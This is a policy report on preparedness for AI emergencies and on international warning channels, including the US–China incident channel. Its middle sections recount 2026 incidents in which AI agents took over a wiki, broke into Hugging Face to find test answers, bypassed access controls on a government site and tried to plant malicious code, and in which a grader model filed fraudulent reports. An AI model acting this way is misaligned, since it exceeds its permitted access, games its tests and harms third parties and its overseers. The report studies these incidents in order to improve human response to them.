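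| Emergency response and review | A plan that covers AI; coordination, review or restoration; an exercise or real incident | Around 40% | About 10 |
| Cross-border warnings and joint exercises | A multinational exercise with an AI scenario; a sharing agreement or joint warnings | Fewer than 30% | At most 7 |
| Incident and near-miss reporting | A reporting channel, a legal duty to report and an incident that officials have handled | Around a quarter | About 6 |

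Governments have evidently found it easier to create institutions than to connect them. More than half have institutions that have done some work, but only about a quarter have a reporting system that officials are known to have used. The low figure for joint exercises matters most for the Venice proposal, because countries that have never practised together will have to learn each other's procedures during the emergency.

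The organisers decided not to combine the grades into a score or ranking for each country, so the index cannot be used to rank China, Britain and the United States overall. Its averages by income group are not enough to compare them either. Britain and the United States belong to a group of 13 high-income countries that did better overall. China is in a group of eight upper-middle-income countries, including Brazil and Indonesia, which had made progress on institutions and on monitoring and response but was weaker on accountability and international coordination. That group's average is a poor guide to China, which builds some of the world's most capable models, because the other seven countries are in very different positions.

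Applying the emergency criteria directly is more informative. China's guidelines for generative AI services and CISA's playbook would probably both count as procedures that cover AI. The American exercises of 2024 fall just within the period. Britain is harder to place because its general arrangements would apply to an AI emergency but don't mention AI, and the assessment counts only rules that address AI specifically. A country with excellent general emergency services could therefore get a lower grade than one that had published a short document about AI.

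### Whether a public document shows real capacity

The index does not treat the adoption of a rule as proof that anyone carried it out, and for exercises and enforcement it uses records of actual events. But the records contain little information about quality. A two-hour discussion of a deepfake scam and a full rehearsal of the response to an escaped model would both count as an exercise with an AI scenario. A country can also get an A without holding any exercise if it has handled a real AI incident, even a minor one.

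A plan can also remain in place after the staff meant to carry it out have left. CISA lost roughly a third of its staff during 2025, after publishing its AI playbook. Because the playbook did not change, an assessment based on documents would give CISA the same credit before and after those losses.

Public documents can understate capacity as well. Governments keep many emergency plans secret because an attacker could exploit them. China published only the "main contents" of its national plan, and Britain's public risk register is a shorter version of a classified assessment. The index's organisers accept that an arrangement may exist even if no public document describes it. They also leave out military uses of AI, though in all three countries the armed forces or intelligence agencies might have the best technical staff for an emergency.

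The most convincing public evidence of preparedness would be a report of an exercise that went badly, with a list of what officials fixed afterwards, but few governments like to publish such reports. Small, checkable facts, such as whether someone answers the emergency number at night, are the next best evidence.

A secret plan can still protect a country's own people, but in an international emergency, foreign officials cannot use a contact point they do not know about, and they may not believe assurances from an agency whose abilities they cannot judge. Governments could share some of their preparation without exposing weaknesses. Mengesha and colleagues suggest exchanging scenarios, because these come from published sources and contain no intelligence. Two governments could each work through the case of an escaped model, keep their ratings private, and tell each other only which office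 to contact.

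## How organisations responded to the AI agent incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several organisations had to work out whom to contact while AI agents were acting outside their limits. They had no agreed international plan, so they relied on their own security staff, people they already knew and the usual practices for handling cyberattacks.

Simon, who works at Microsoft, a large investor in OpenAI, studied two of these incidents in his September 2026 paper. OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki in one and broke into Hugging Face in the other. The paper does not cover the British security test that July or most of the cases OpenAI disclosed later, though these are useful for comparison.

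### The German wiki

While working on web research tasks, OpenAI's agents posted thousands of messages to one another on DseWiki, a site for German-speaking programmers that had received about twenty edits in ten years. Willison dates the first posts to 24 May. The wiki's moderator began deleting pages, but the agents made backup copies. Some accounts had names such as "OpenAIResearcher", but anyone can choose such a name. A moderator who suspects that an AI company's agents have taken over a website has no obvious office to report it to. According to Simon, the group broke up when the agents' runs ended.

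The public learned of this from outside researchers. Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd found the posts in late August while looking for signs of unauthorised agent activity, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI agents allegedly hijacked a German programming wiki in May*. Their group, the Nightingale Collective, published its findings on 4 September. The next day, more than three months after the posts began, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports. The company denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation and disputed the word "hacking", according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668*. Within days, researchers had found traces of what seemed to be OpenAI's agents on more websites, Fortune (2026) reported.

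It is unclear which governments knew about the wiki, or when. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* quotes OpenAI as saying it was working with "dozens of government regulatory agencies worldwide", but this was about such issues in general. New York State Assembly member Alex Bores asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU, according to Fortune (2026). OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) mentions an EU investigation, though an AI system wrote that summary. These statements all date from September, and none shows that OpenAI warned a government while its agents were still posting.

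### The Hugging Face intrusion

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for the answers to the hacking test OpenAI had given them. OpenAI's technical report and the two companies' public statements include enough dates to reconstruct the response.

| Date in 2026 | What the companies knew and did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
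| 27 June | After a security alert, OpenAI staff traced unusual activity to agents in a hacking test; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5–7 July | After an outage, OpenAI took the affected software offline, told its maker about a flaw and resumed testing |
| 11–13 July | The agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing whose AI was responsible |
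| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to stolen credentials; it compared notes with Hugging Face, found the connection and began shutting down the test |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly admitted that its models were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports |

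The failure began inside OpenAI, where staff had correctly traced the activity to agents with an unapproved message board by 27 June but let the test continue. The leaders who handled the July outage did not understand the message board's significance. No treaty or hotline could have helped at that point, because the company had not recognised its own evidence as a warning. Simon notes that only a handful of the agents considered alerting a person, and none did.

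OpenAI had a written procedure for detecting, investigating and externally reporting critical safety incidents, set out in its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026.

The delay from 17 to 20 July had a different cause. The two companies were already in touch, but OpenAI was asking questions as a possible victim. Hugging Face later told OpenAI that its investigation had found the name of one of OpenAI's own servers. If Hugging Face had found that name by 17 July, the two security teams could have identified the source three days earlier by discussing it properly. During those three days the agents were still active inside OpenAI, and on 19 July they gained administrator control of one of its research clusters.

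Hugging Face had less information but stopped the attack on its own systems two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Its staff wanted AI models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the commercial models they tried first refused because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Few emergency plans would have included this obstacle. The staff instead used a downloadable Chinese model on their own computers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advises other organisations to have a suitable model ready before an incident. A government response team would also need one, or an agreement with a developer to lift the filters in an emergency.

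Stopping the agents at the source, on computers that OpenAI controlled, took longer. OpenAI began ending the tests soon after the alert on 19 July. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work involving that family of models, but on 29 July the company found another version and shut it down.

OpenAI notified Hugging Face and the maker of the faulty software. In its first public statement and later updates, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had also used accounts on four other services, and that it would keep notifying the owners of affected services directly. Hugging Face said it had reported to law enforcement agencies, which it did not name. Neither company described any other report to a public authority. OpenAI's account of its initial response mentions lawyers, security consultants and outside researchers but no government. OpenAI may still have told one, since the state laws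 on incident reporting keep reports confidential.

The companies also differed in how quickly they published details. By 28 July, Hugging Face had published a 23-page report, while OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its statement (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). OpenAI published its full account four weeks later.

That account includes changes that address the failures of May and June. Staff now have 30 minutes to establish that an alert of the most severe kind is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. This is a clear improvement on leaving the decision to whoever was on call. OpenAI is also writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, who may stop a test and who may approve restarting it. The company says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the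 intrusion, but this estimate may be optimistic because the company made it after adjusting its monitoring methods with hindsight.

### The British test

A week after OpenAI's admission, Britain's AI Security Institute found that agents in one of its own tests had targeted real people and organisations. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and an OpenAI model took the other two. The most serious was an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project.

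The activity began on 25 July, and the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July. Staff began checking the agents' records within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. OpenAI's staff had received a comparable alert on 27 June and let their test continue, so the institute's decision to stop first and investigate afterwards explains the difference more than technology does.

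AISI took longer to detect the activity than to contain it. It had deliberately given the agents internet access without dedicated live monitoring of the test, and general security software took up to three days to detect the problem. The project's maintainer had refused the code. AISI says that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on people being careful.

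The institute published its report on 5 August, eight days after the alert, according to Willison (2026). By then it had told GitHub, the site that hosts the software project. The two had worked together to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. The institute also planned an outside review by METR. Its staff later scanned about 40,000 records of past tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

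This case also offers the only sign that one government warned another. According to a reader's comment on *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026), the institute promptly brought in Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the model developers and CAISI, the institute's American counterpart. A blog comment is weak evidence, though its author seems to be summarising the institute's technical report. The claim is plausible because the models came from American companies. If it is right, the warning passed between technical staff without a treaty or a hotline.

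### OpenAI's later disclosures

On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and announced a new process for staff to report safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). It added four more in October, which brought the total on its disclosure page to 19. All four had happened in June, but OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

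OpenAI rated two of the four incidents "critical". In one of these, a model got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Another AI model, used to grade the work, marked some of the resulting answers correct. OpenAI did not name the government, so outsiders cannot tell whether that government knows an American company's model took its data.

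OpenAI has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and testing, and extended its monitoring to all of that work. But monitoring that relies on AI has weaknesses. In an incident from 6 October, one of the company's automated graders tried to submit fraudulent reports of its findings.

Other developers can learn from OpenAI's disclosures, and the company deserves credit for publishing cases that nobody else had found. But it also decides what counts as an incident, how serious it is and which details to leave out. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases of misbehaving agents from several major developers. OpenAI's list may therefore be long partly because the company has been more open than others.

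### Simon's diagnosis

Simon studies crisis informatics, or how people use communication technology in disasters. He compared each kind of behaviour that investigators had documented in the two incidents with established ideas from disaster research. He tried to separate the agents' own words from both the investigators' paraphrases and his own interpretation, and he treated a match as weaker if it appeared in only one incident. His main conclusion is that the agents improvised a channel when they had no approved one, much as people do when telephone networks fail.

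He also concludes that the responsible organisations failed to coordinate. The incidents were disclosed late and unevenly, OpenAI could redact the fullest independent account of the Hugging Face intrusion, and the best evidence remains sealed. OpenAI acknowledged that there was no agreed standard for disclosure. He bases this conclusion more on the public record than on his method, and he did not interview the people who responded. The dates still support his conclusion, especially the three days in July when two companies investigated the same attack separately.

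He proposes that AI laboratories, cloud providers and regulators agree on three things:

- a common definition of a reportable incident;
- a preserved record of the evidence;
- terms on which independent investigators can have access to it.

His precedent is a joint procedure that Israeli and Jordanian emergency workers developed for using social media in a shared disaster. In an exercise with real rescuers, the team using social media found 95.45 per cent of the simulated casualties, compared with 86.36 per cent for the team without it. These figures are consistent with 21 and 19 casualties out of 22, so they are weak evidence of effectiveness. The more useful lesson is that professionals from two countries with difficult relations could write a procedure together and practise it.

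A common definition would have helped most with the wiki incident, because OpenAI had no outside standard for deciding whether to disclose it. The definition would have needed to include near misses, or the warnings of May and June would still have stayed inside the company. Preserving evidence seems to have been a smaller problem, since OpenAI kept the storage of the software it took offline on 5 July and the Nightingale researchers could rebuild deleted pages from the wiki's edit history.

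Giving outside investigators access is harder. METR wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, run the models involved and analyse their training data. OpenAI has encrypted and locked away the model that did most of the damage, which is sensible but stops outsiders from reproducing its behaviour. An agreement could set out who may reopen such a model and under what safeguards.

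All three measures would mainly improve what happens after an incident. None would establish whom a company should call during one or how soon, or give anybody the authority to stop a test. Simon has proposed designating an authority to coordinate the response to large cyberattacks on states. A similar authority for AI incidents would fill more of this gap than a shared definition would.

### Whether existing channels coped

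The response was arguably good enough. Nobody was hurt, as far as published reports show. Hugging Face lost some internal data and credentials but found no tampering with its public models and data. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. The companies used familiar cybersecurity practices, such as cancelling stolen credentials and telling software makers about flaws, and the British institute contained its incident in an hour. On this view, engineers were already solving the problem, and an international body would have added meetings without improving the response.

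This is persuasive about repairing the damage but much less so about finding its source. Hugging Face could block the agents from its own systems but could not switch them off, and they kept working inside OpenAI for days. The harm also stayed small partly because the agents were looking for answers to a test. With the same access, a system trying to destroy data or disrupt other companies could have done far more harm before 20 July.

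Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* criticised the many people who discounted the intrusion at the time. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of the outside investigators, calls the intrusion a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The dozens of smaller incidents that have come to light suggest that there may be more warnings. But OpenAI took months to find several of its own incidents, so it is less certain that anyone outside the company would hear of future ones in time.

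A larger emergency would probably be harder to handle in ways that these incidents did not test. Each organisation could stop its agents by ending runs on its own computers. If a model had copied itself to rented machines in several countries, neither OpenAI nor the British institute could have stopped it alone. No minister had to decide within hours whether to cut off a data centre, or whether an intrusion was an act of war. The incidents are better evidence about the early steps of a response, which would be the same in a larger emergency. During those steps, even experienced security teams overlooked warnings and took days to connect an attack with its source.

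The organisations involved also had good reasons to help each other. OpenAI and Hugging Face already did business together, and the British institute tests American models with their makers' cooperation. If an American model had attacked a Chinese company's systems in July, or the reverse, the companies would have had no such relationship to rely on. The United States and China did not agree on a channel for warnings of this kind until two months later.

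## The US–China incident channel and other arrangements between governments

The United States proposed a warning channel to China in September 2026, during trade talks in New York. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed in Beijing in May to start a new round of talks on AI safety. The earlier talks, in Geneva in May 2024, did not lead to a second meeting. Chow also reports that former American officials think talks would give Washington a better idea of China's advances and vulnerabilities. That argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it gives Chinese officials, who can also read it, little reason to be frank.

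Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the proposal on 20 September, after a weekend of talks with the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng. Bessent wanted a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, as Sedensky (2026) reports in *Bessent*. The Chinese account, a Xinhua report reprinted by China Daily as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), mentions AI in only one sentence, without details. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said that export controls on advanced chips were not on the agenda of the AI talks, according to Caixin's *贝森特称美方提议建立中美AI安全通报机制 将提请峰会考虑* (2026). Leaving them out was probably wise, because they are one of the two countries' main disputes over AI, and officials could then discuss accidents without either side having to make concessions.

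On 24 September, China's commerce ministry called the New York meeting the first dialogue on AI within the existing trade talks, with He and Bessent in charge, according to CCTV's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). The trade teams had the advantage of already knowing each other, having just held their eighth round of talks. But neither man leads an agency that would respond to an escaped model. A channel within the trade talks might also go unused during the next tariff dispute between the two countries.

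### Two versions of one agreement

Xi's state visit to Washington lasted from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on the last evening. China's list followed the next day, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives it in full. AI is the seventh of the eight items on China's list. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' passages on AI, which are the same except for a few words.

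| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | The countries agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | The countries agree to establish one for "AI incidents" |

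President Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence." *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports a White House announcement that the United States and China had agreed to use the term. The Chinese government then published a text that did not use it.

This is probably a difference of branding, not policy, but it could still cause trouble. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far beyond human ability in almost every field. That definition would exclude the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and perhaps every system yet built. Nobody in the White House seems to intend this. It is easier to imagine someone reading "SI" as only the most advanced models, which would give an official an excuse not to report an accident with an older or smaller one. Agreeing on five or six examples of a reportable incident would settle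 the matter better than debating the name.

Neither government has published a signed agreement. Kelly and colleagues wrote on the afternoon of 25 September, hours before the White House list appeared, that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. That description still seems fair. The two governments issued separate summaries of what they had agreed, and in both the channel is something they will set up.

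The last item on the Chinese list is a separate agreement between the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". This could matter as much, because if an AI agent got into a radar network or a naval base, the armed forces would be the first to ask whether it was an attack, and they would want to ask the other country's military directly.

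### What happened in November

Officials left the details for the next meeting. On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, suggested asking the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (2026). The answer fits an arrangement that the trade officials run, but it gave the public no name or date.

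The nearest thing to a published agenda comes from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. In Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, people involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side explain that time had been very short in September, and that both countries planned to take up specific questions in November. The post suggests three subjects:

- a common way to classify and grade risks, including which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control;
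- the rules for notification, including which incidents to report, how soon, with what information, and what happens if a country fails to report;
- a larger role for other countries in the discussion.

The second item covers most of what the September texts lack. The post also argues that without notification neither side can build a record of cases, which people need in order to learn how the risks develop. This is a better argument for including near misses than either government has made officially. However, a social media post does not commit either government to anything, even when its author has good sources.

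Bessent, the American official in charge, returned to the subject on 10 November, seven weeks after the summit, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. The two governments were still establishing a direct channel to warn each other promptly of a serious incident, according to *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) adds that he wanted the dialogue to cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to maintain human oversight.

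Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) reports that he counted this among the trip's main achievements. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi had agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding is broader, since it covers all military decisions that use AI, but looser, since a person can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it. It has some bearing on emergencies, because a warning that an intrusion was an accident is useful only if a person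 receives it before any retaliation begins.

It is unclear whether the promised dialogue took place in November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had still not announced a separate date for it as of 17 November. A week later, Caixin published Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) with a caption that still gave November as the month of the next round. As of 5 December, there appeared to be no public report of a meeting or published result. Officials may have met privately or treated their conversations in Shenzhen as the November exchange, but if so, they have not told the companies and agencies that would need to use the channel.

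### The seven questions

| Question | What officials have made public | What they have not |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | The two governments; Bessent and He led the first talks | Which office runs each end, who staffs it and at what hours |
| What triggers action? | "AI incidents" or "SI incidents"; Bessent speaks of serious ones | Any definition or threshold; whether near misses count |
| Who is told, and how fast? | The other government, promptly, by Bessent's account | Any deadline, and what starts the clock |
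| What information is shared? | Nothing | The contents of a warning and what stays confidential |
| What may responders do? | Nothing | Whether a country can ask for help, evidence or a shutdown |
| Has the arrangement been exercised or used? | No known test, drill or warning | Whether the channel works yet |
| What follows if someone does not comply? | Nothing | Whether a country has any duty to use the channel |

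A hypothetical case shows why the missing answers matter. At 6 p.m. on a Friday in December (10 a.m. on Saturday in Beijing), engineers in San Francisco discover that their company's AI agents have broken into the computers of a Chinese port. No federal AI law requires the company to tell anyone in Washington. California's law might require a report to a state office, but not if nobody is in danger and the agents deceived no one. The company could call the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests its models. Staff there would then have to find out on a Friday night who operates the channel and persuade that person that the incident was serious enough to use it.

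The Chinese government might well learn of the incident before the US government does. If the port counts as critical infrastructure, its operator must report a serious incident to the authorities within one hour. Chinese officials could therefore call first to ask who was attacking the port. An American official who had heard nothing from the company could only say "we don't know" and promise to find out, which may sound evasive to a government under attack, even though it is true.

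Three steps would help the two governments reach each other much faster in an emergency. Each government could name an office that answers at any hour. The American office could keep emergency telephone numbers for the large developers, which New York and Illinois will collect from January 2027, though for their own use. The two governments could also agree on a short first message like the one in the nuclear notification convention. They could do all this without defining loss of control or taking a view on who is ahead in AI.

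Somebody must also decide what happens after the call. The Chinese side might want the company to stop every running copy of the model, hand over its logs or send engineers. The American side might agree to stop the model but refuse to hand over the logs. In the Hugging Face case, the security teams of two private companies could settle such questions between themselves. A company may need a lawyer's opinion, and perhaps an export licence, before it sends technical records of an unreleased model to a Chinese state agency. It would be much better to ask for both before the emergency.

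### Earlier lines between Washington and Beijing

Earlier crisis lines between the two countries have a poor record. The presidents have had a direct telephone link since 1998. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. President Clinton tried to telephone President Jiang Zemin to apologise, but Jiang did not take his call until a week later. In April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near the island of Hainan, and the Chinese pilot died. American officials spent the first hours trying to find someone in Beijing who would answer the telephone. China held the American crew for eleven days.

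The two defence ministries agreed on their own hotline in 2008. Kurt Campbell, President Biden's senior official for Asia, complained in 2021 that the few times Americans had used a hotline to China, it had rung for hours in an empty room. In August 2022, China cancelled several regular military talks in protest at Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan as speaker of the US House of Representatives. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked to speak to his counterpart. China refused, and later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. The military talks resumed only after Biden and Xi Jinping met that November.

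The closest precedent for an AI channel is a line for cybercrime. Presidents Obama and Xi agreed in September 2015 that each country would respond promptly to the other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity, and that a hotline would handle cases that stalled. This agreement was more specific than the 2026 AI agreement because it set out what each side could ask for. Senior officials were to review the work twice a year. Under President Trump, a new dialogue replaced that arrangement in 2017, met once that October, and lapsed as relations worsened. The technical contacts fell out of use without any dramatic failure.

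The unanswered calls have several explanations. A Chinese general or minister often has no authority to speak until the leadership has settled on a position, which can take days. Beijing has also used silence to show anger, so contact stops when it would be most useful. Some Chinese strategists also distrust hotlines in principle, comparing them to seat belts that encourage reckless driving. They argue that the United States should reduce the risk of accidents by keeping its ships and planes further away.

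This last objection may apply less to AI accidents, because neither country causes them deliberately to pressure the other. The first two problems remain. An official who must wait for instructions cannot help with a model that is moving between data centres by the hour. An intrusion into Chinese computers would also be the kind of event that angers leaders before they know what caused it.

Contact has sometimes worked. In October 2020, American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared an attack by the United States. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, telephoned his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, who took the call, and assured him that no attack was coming. The two men had spoken before, there was no new incident to be angry about, and Milley's message was simple. If officials prepared for it, a warning about an AI accident could also be simple and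 pass between people who had already spoken, but it would necessarily follow a new incident.

People often compare the new channel to the line between Washington and Moscow, which had a better record. Like the texts of 2026, the agreement of June 1963 set no threshold for using the line and did not oblige either country to send anything. But an annex specified the equipment at each end and the route of the cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and each government agreed to deliver messages to its leader promptly. Operators began work within about ten weeks and exchanged test messages every hour. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship by mistake during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, President Johnson used the line to tell the Soviet leadership that the American planes heading towards the area were going to help the ship. The message worked because the Soviet side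 received it quickly and could compare it with what the planes then did.

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union added permanently staffed centres, which exchanged routine notices of missile launches and inspections. This routine traffic was valuable because, in a crisis, the staff on both sides would be using a system they had used the day before. An AI channel could build the same habit with little effort, through a daily test message and an occasional notice of a vulnerability that both governments want fixed.

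### A real advance or an empty one?

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the Washington summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the working groups it created because they could stop disputes from escalating. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Sedensky that a notification mechanism between the two countries would set a precedent for others.

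The grounds for calling the channel an advance are stronger. The two governments that host most of the leading developers have each said, in nearly the same words, that they should tell each other about AI incidents. Their presidents personally approved the channel, which matters in a system where officials wait for instructions. Two years after the Venice statement, the heads of both governments had adopted one small part of it. The 1963 hotline agreement also showed that a line can be worth having without a perfect threshold.

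Christopher LaRoche is more doubtful, according to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He argues that the two countries share neither criteria for when an incident deserves a warning nor an understanding of how to respond to one, so either could mistake a technical event for an attack. Berkowitz likewise notes that nobody knows which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, thinks cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could prevent even that.

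LaRoche's objection is sound, but it matters more for some uses of the channel than for others. If Chinese officials see an intrusion under way, they can ask Washington about it without shared criteria, as long as someone competent answers. The lack of criteria does much more harm to voluntary warnings, in which one government reports an accident that the other has not yet noticed. The reporting government would be admitting a failure, exposing one of its leading companies and perhaps revealing what an unreleased model can do, so its officials will find reasons to wait unless a rule obliges them to call.

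A government could also misuse a channel by reporting a cyberattack it had ordered as the work of a runaway model. The victim would have no quick way to check, and this possibility makes honest warnings less credible too. If the first call came with some evidence, such as the addresses of the servers the agents were using, the victim could check these against its own records and start blocking them. In July 2026 the name of a single server was enough to connect OpenAI with the attack on Hugging Face.

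The two governments have made a political commitment that seemed unlikely a year earlier, but they have not shown that they have a working emergency arrangement. A drill would be the easiest test. If officials in both capitals worked through the case of the Chinese port, they would learn within an hour whether the people at each end knew whom to call next.

California might act sooner than the federal government. Jerry McNerney, a state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that the state could try cooperation first and build trust, and that others could follow. California has already signed non-binding climate agreements with China. But the US Constitution limits what a state can promise a foreign government, and SB 53 allows the state's emergency office to share incident reports with federal agencies but not foreign ones. A Californian pilot could develop common terms or run an exercise, but it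 could not easily be used to send warnings during a real incident.

### Countries outside the channel

A US–China channel would not help other governments. In June 2026, during internal training and testing, one of OpenAI's models got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service, according to EconoTimes. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia would have no place in a US–China channel and would depend on the company, the American government or one of the wider bodies that governments have created since 2023.

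The International Network of AI Safety Institutes looks the most promising, since Australia and the United States were both founding members, but its work is scientific. Members have tested models together, including AI agents, to find out whether teams working in different countries and languages reach the same results. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which describes the work accurately. Members are not required to report incidents to one another. The network has no duty officer, and its founding document contains no emergency plan.

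Still, the network has produced a group of specialists who know each other, which is useful in a crisis. The British institute's reported warning to its American counterpart in July 2026 passed between two members. Colleagues on good terms will often do more than a rule requires, but a busy or cautious official may tell nobody. China was not a founding member, so the warning in the port example would have had no such route.

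Besides its common reporting framework for AI incidents, the OECD runs a public monitor that uses software to collect news reports about them from around the world. The monitor can include an incident only after journalists report it, which in the case of the German wiki was more than three months after the incident began. The OECD does not take emergency calls, nobody has to send it a report, and China is not a member.

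### The United Nations and American opposition

The United Nations has the widest membership but has so far had the least to do with emergencies. In December 2023, an advisory body appointed by the secretary-general listed monitoring risks, reporting incidents and coordinating an emergency response among the tasks that international institutions might one day perform for AI. The body's final report, published in September 2024 within days of the Venice statement, did not recommend creating an agency to do this work.

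The General Assembly instead created two more modest bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty members, who serve as individuals, with no more than two from any country. It produces a yearly summary of the evidence, which may inform policy but not prescribe it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting for governments and others. The resolution set its first session for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027. Both bodies deal only with civilian uses of AI. The panel's yearly reports can tell governments whether loss of control is becoming more likely, but they are too infrequent to alert governments when it happens.

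The American government objects even to these. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to bring AI under centralised control and global governance. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. American diplomats argued that the UN had exceeded its mandate.

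China takes the opposite position, at least in public. Asked whether the dialogue with the United States is enough to govern AI worldwide, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said on 28 September that China was willing to keep talking to Washington but wanted the UN to be the main channel for global governance (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). China gives up little by supporting the UN while American opposition keeps the UN from doing very much.

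The American objection has some force against rules for companies, because negotiations among nearly two hundred governments are slow and many of those governments have no advanced AI industry to regulate. The objection has much less force against an alert system, which would set out when states should warn each other and would not regulate their companies' products. The United States belongs to both nuclear conventions of 1986 and has not treated them as a form of world government over reactors. Kratsios's position does not rule out a similar agreement on AI accidents, and Bessent's proposal to China shows that the administration accepts the basic idea when there are only two parties.

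In May 2024 the UN opened a worldwide directory of contact points for cybersecurity, which might help in an AI emergency. Each participating state names a diplomat and a technical specialist whom other states can reach about a serious incident, and UN staff send regular test messages to see who replies. Joining is voluntary, and no state has to issue a warning. The directory would be useful if an AI agent broke into a foreign hospital's computer systems, but less useful if a model had copied itself abroad and done nothing yet, because the specialist who answered might not regard that as a cybersecurity incident.

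### How these bodies compare with the Venice proposal

Governments have spread some of the functions that the Venice signatories wanted to give a single body over several arrangements.

| Arrangement | Are the US and China both inside? | Duty to send or receive alerts | Role in a response | Closest to the Venice body in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China channel | Yes | None published | None published | Warnings between governments |
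| Network of AI institutes | The US was a founding member, China was not | None | None | Links between national technical bodies |
| OECD monitor and framework | Only the US | None | None | Common terms for incidents |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | The dialogue is open to both; panel members serve as individuals | None | None | Worldwide reach and shared evidence |
| UN cyber directory | Open to both | None; it lists contacts | None | Named contact points |

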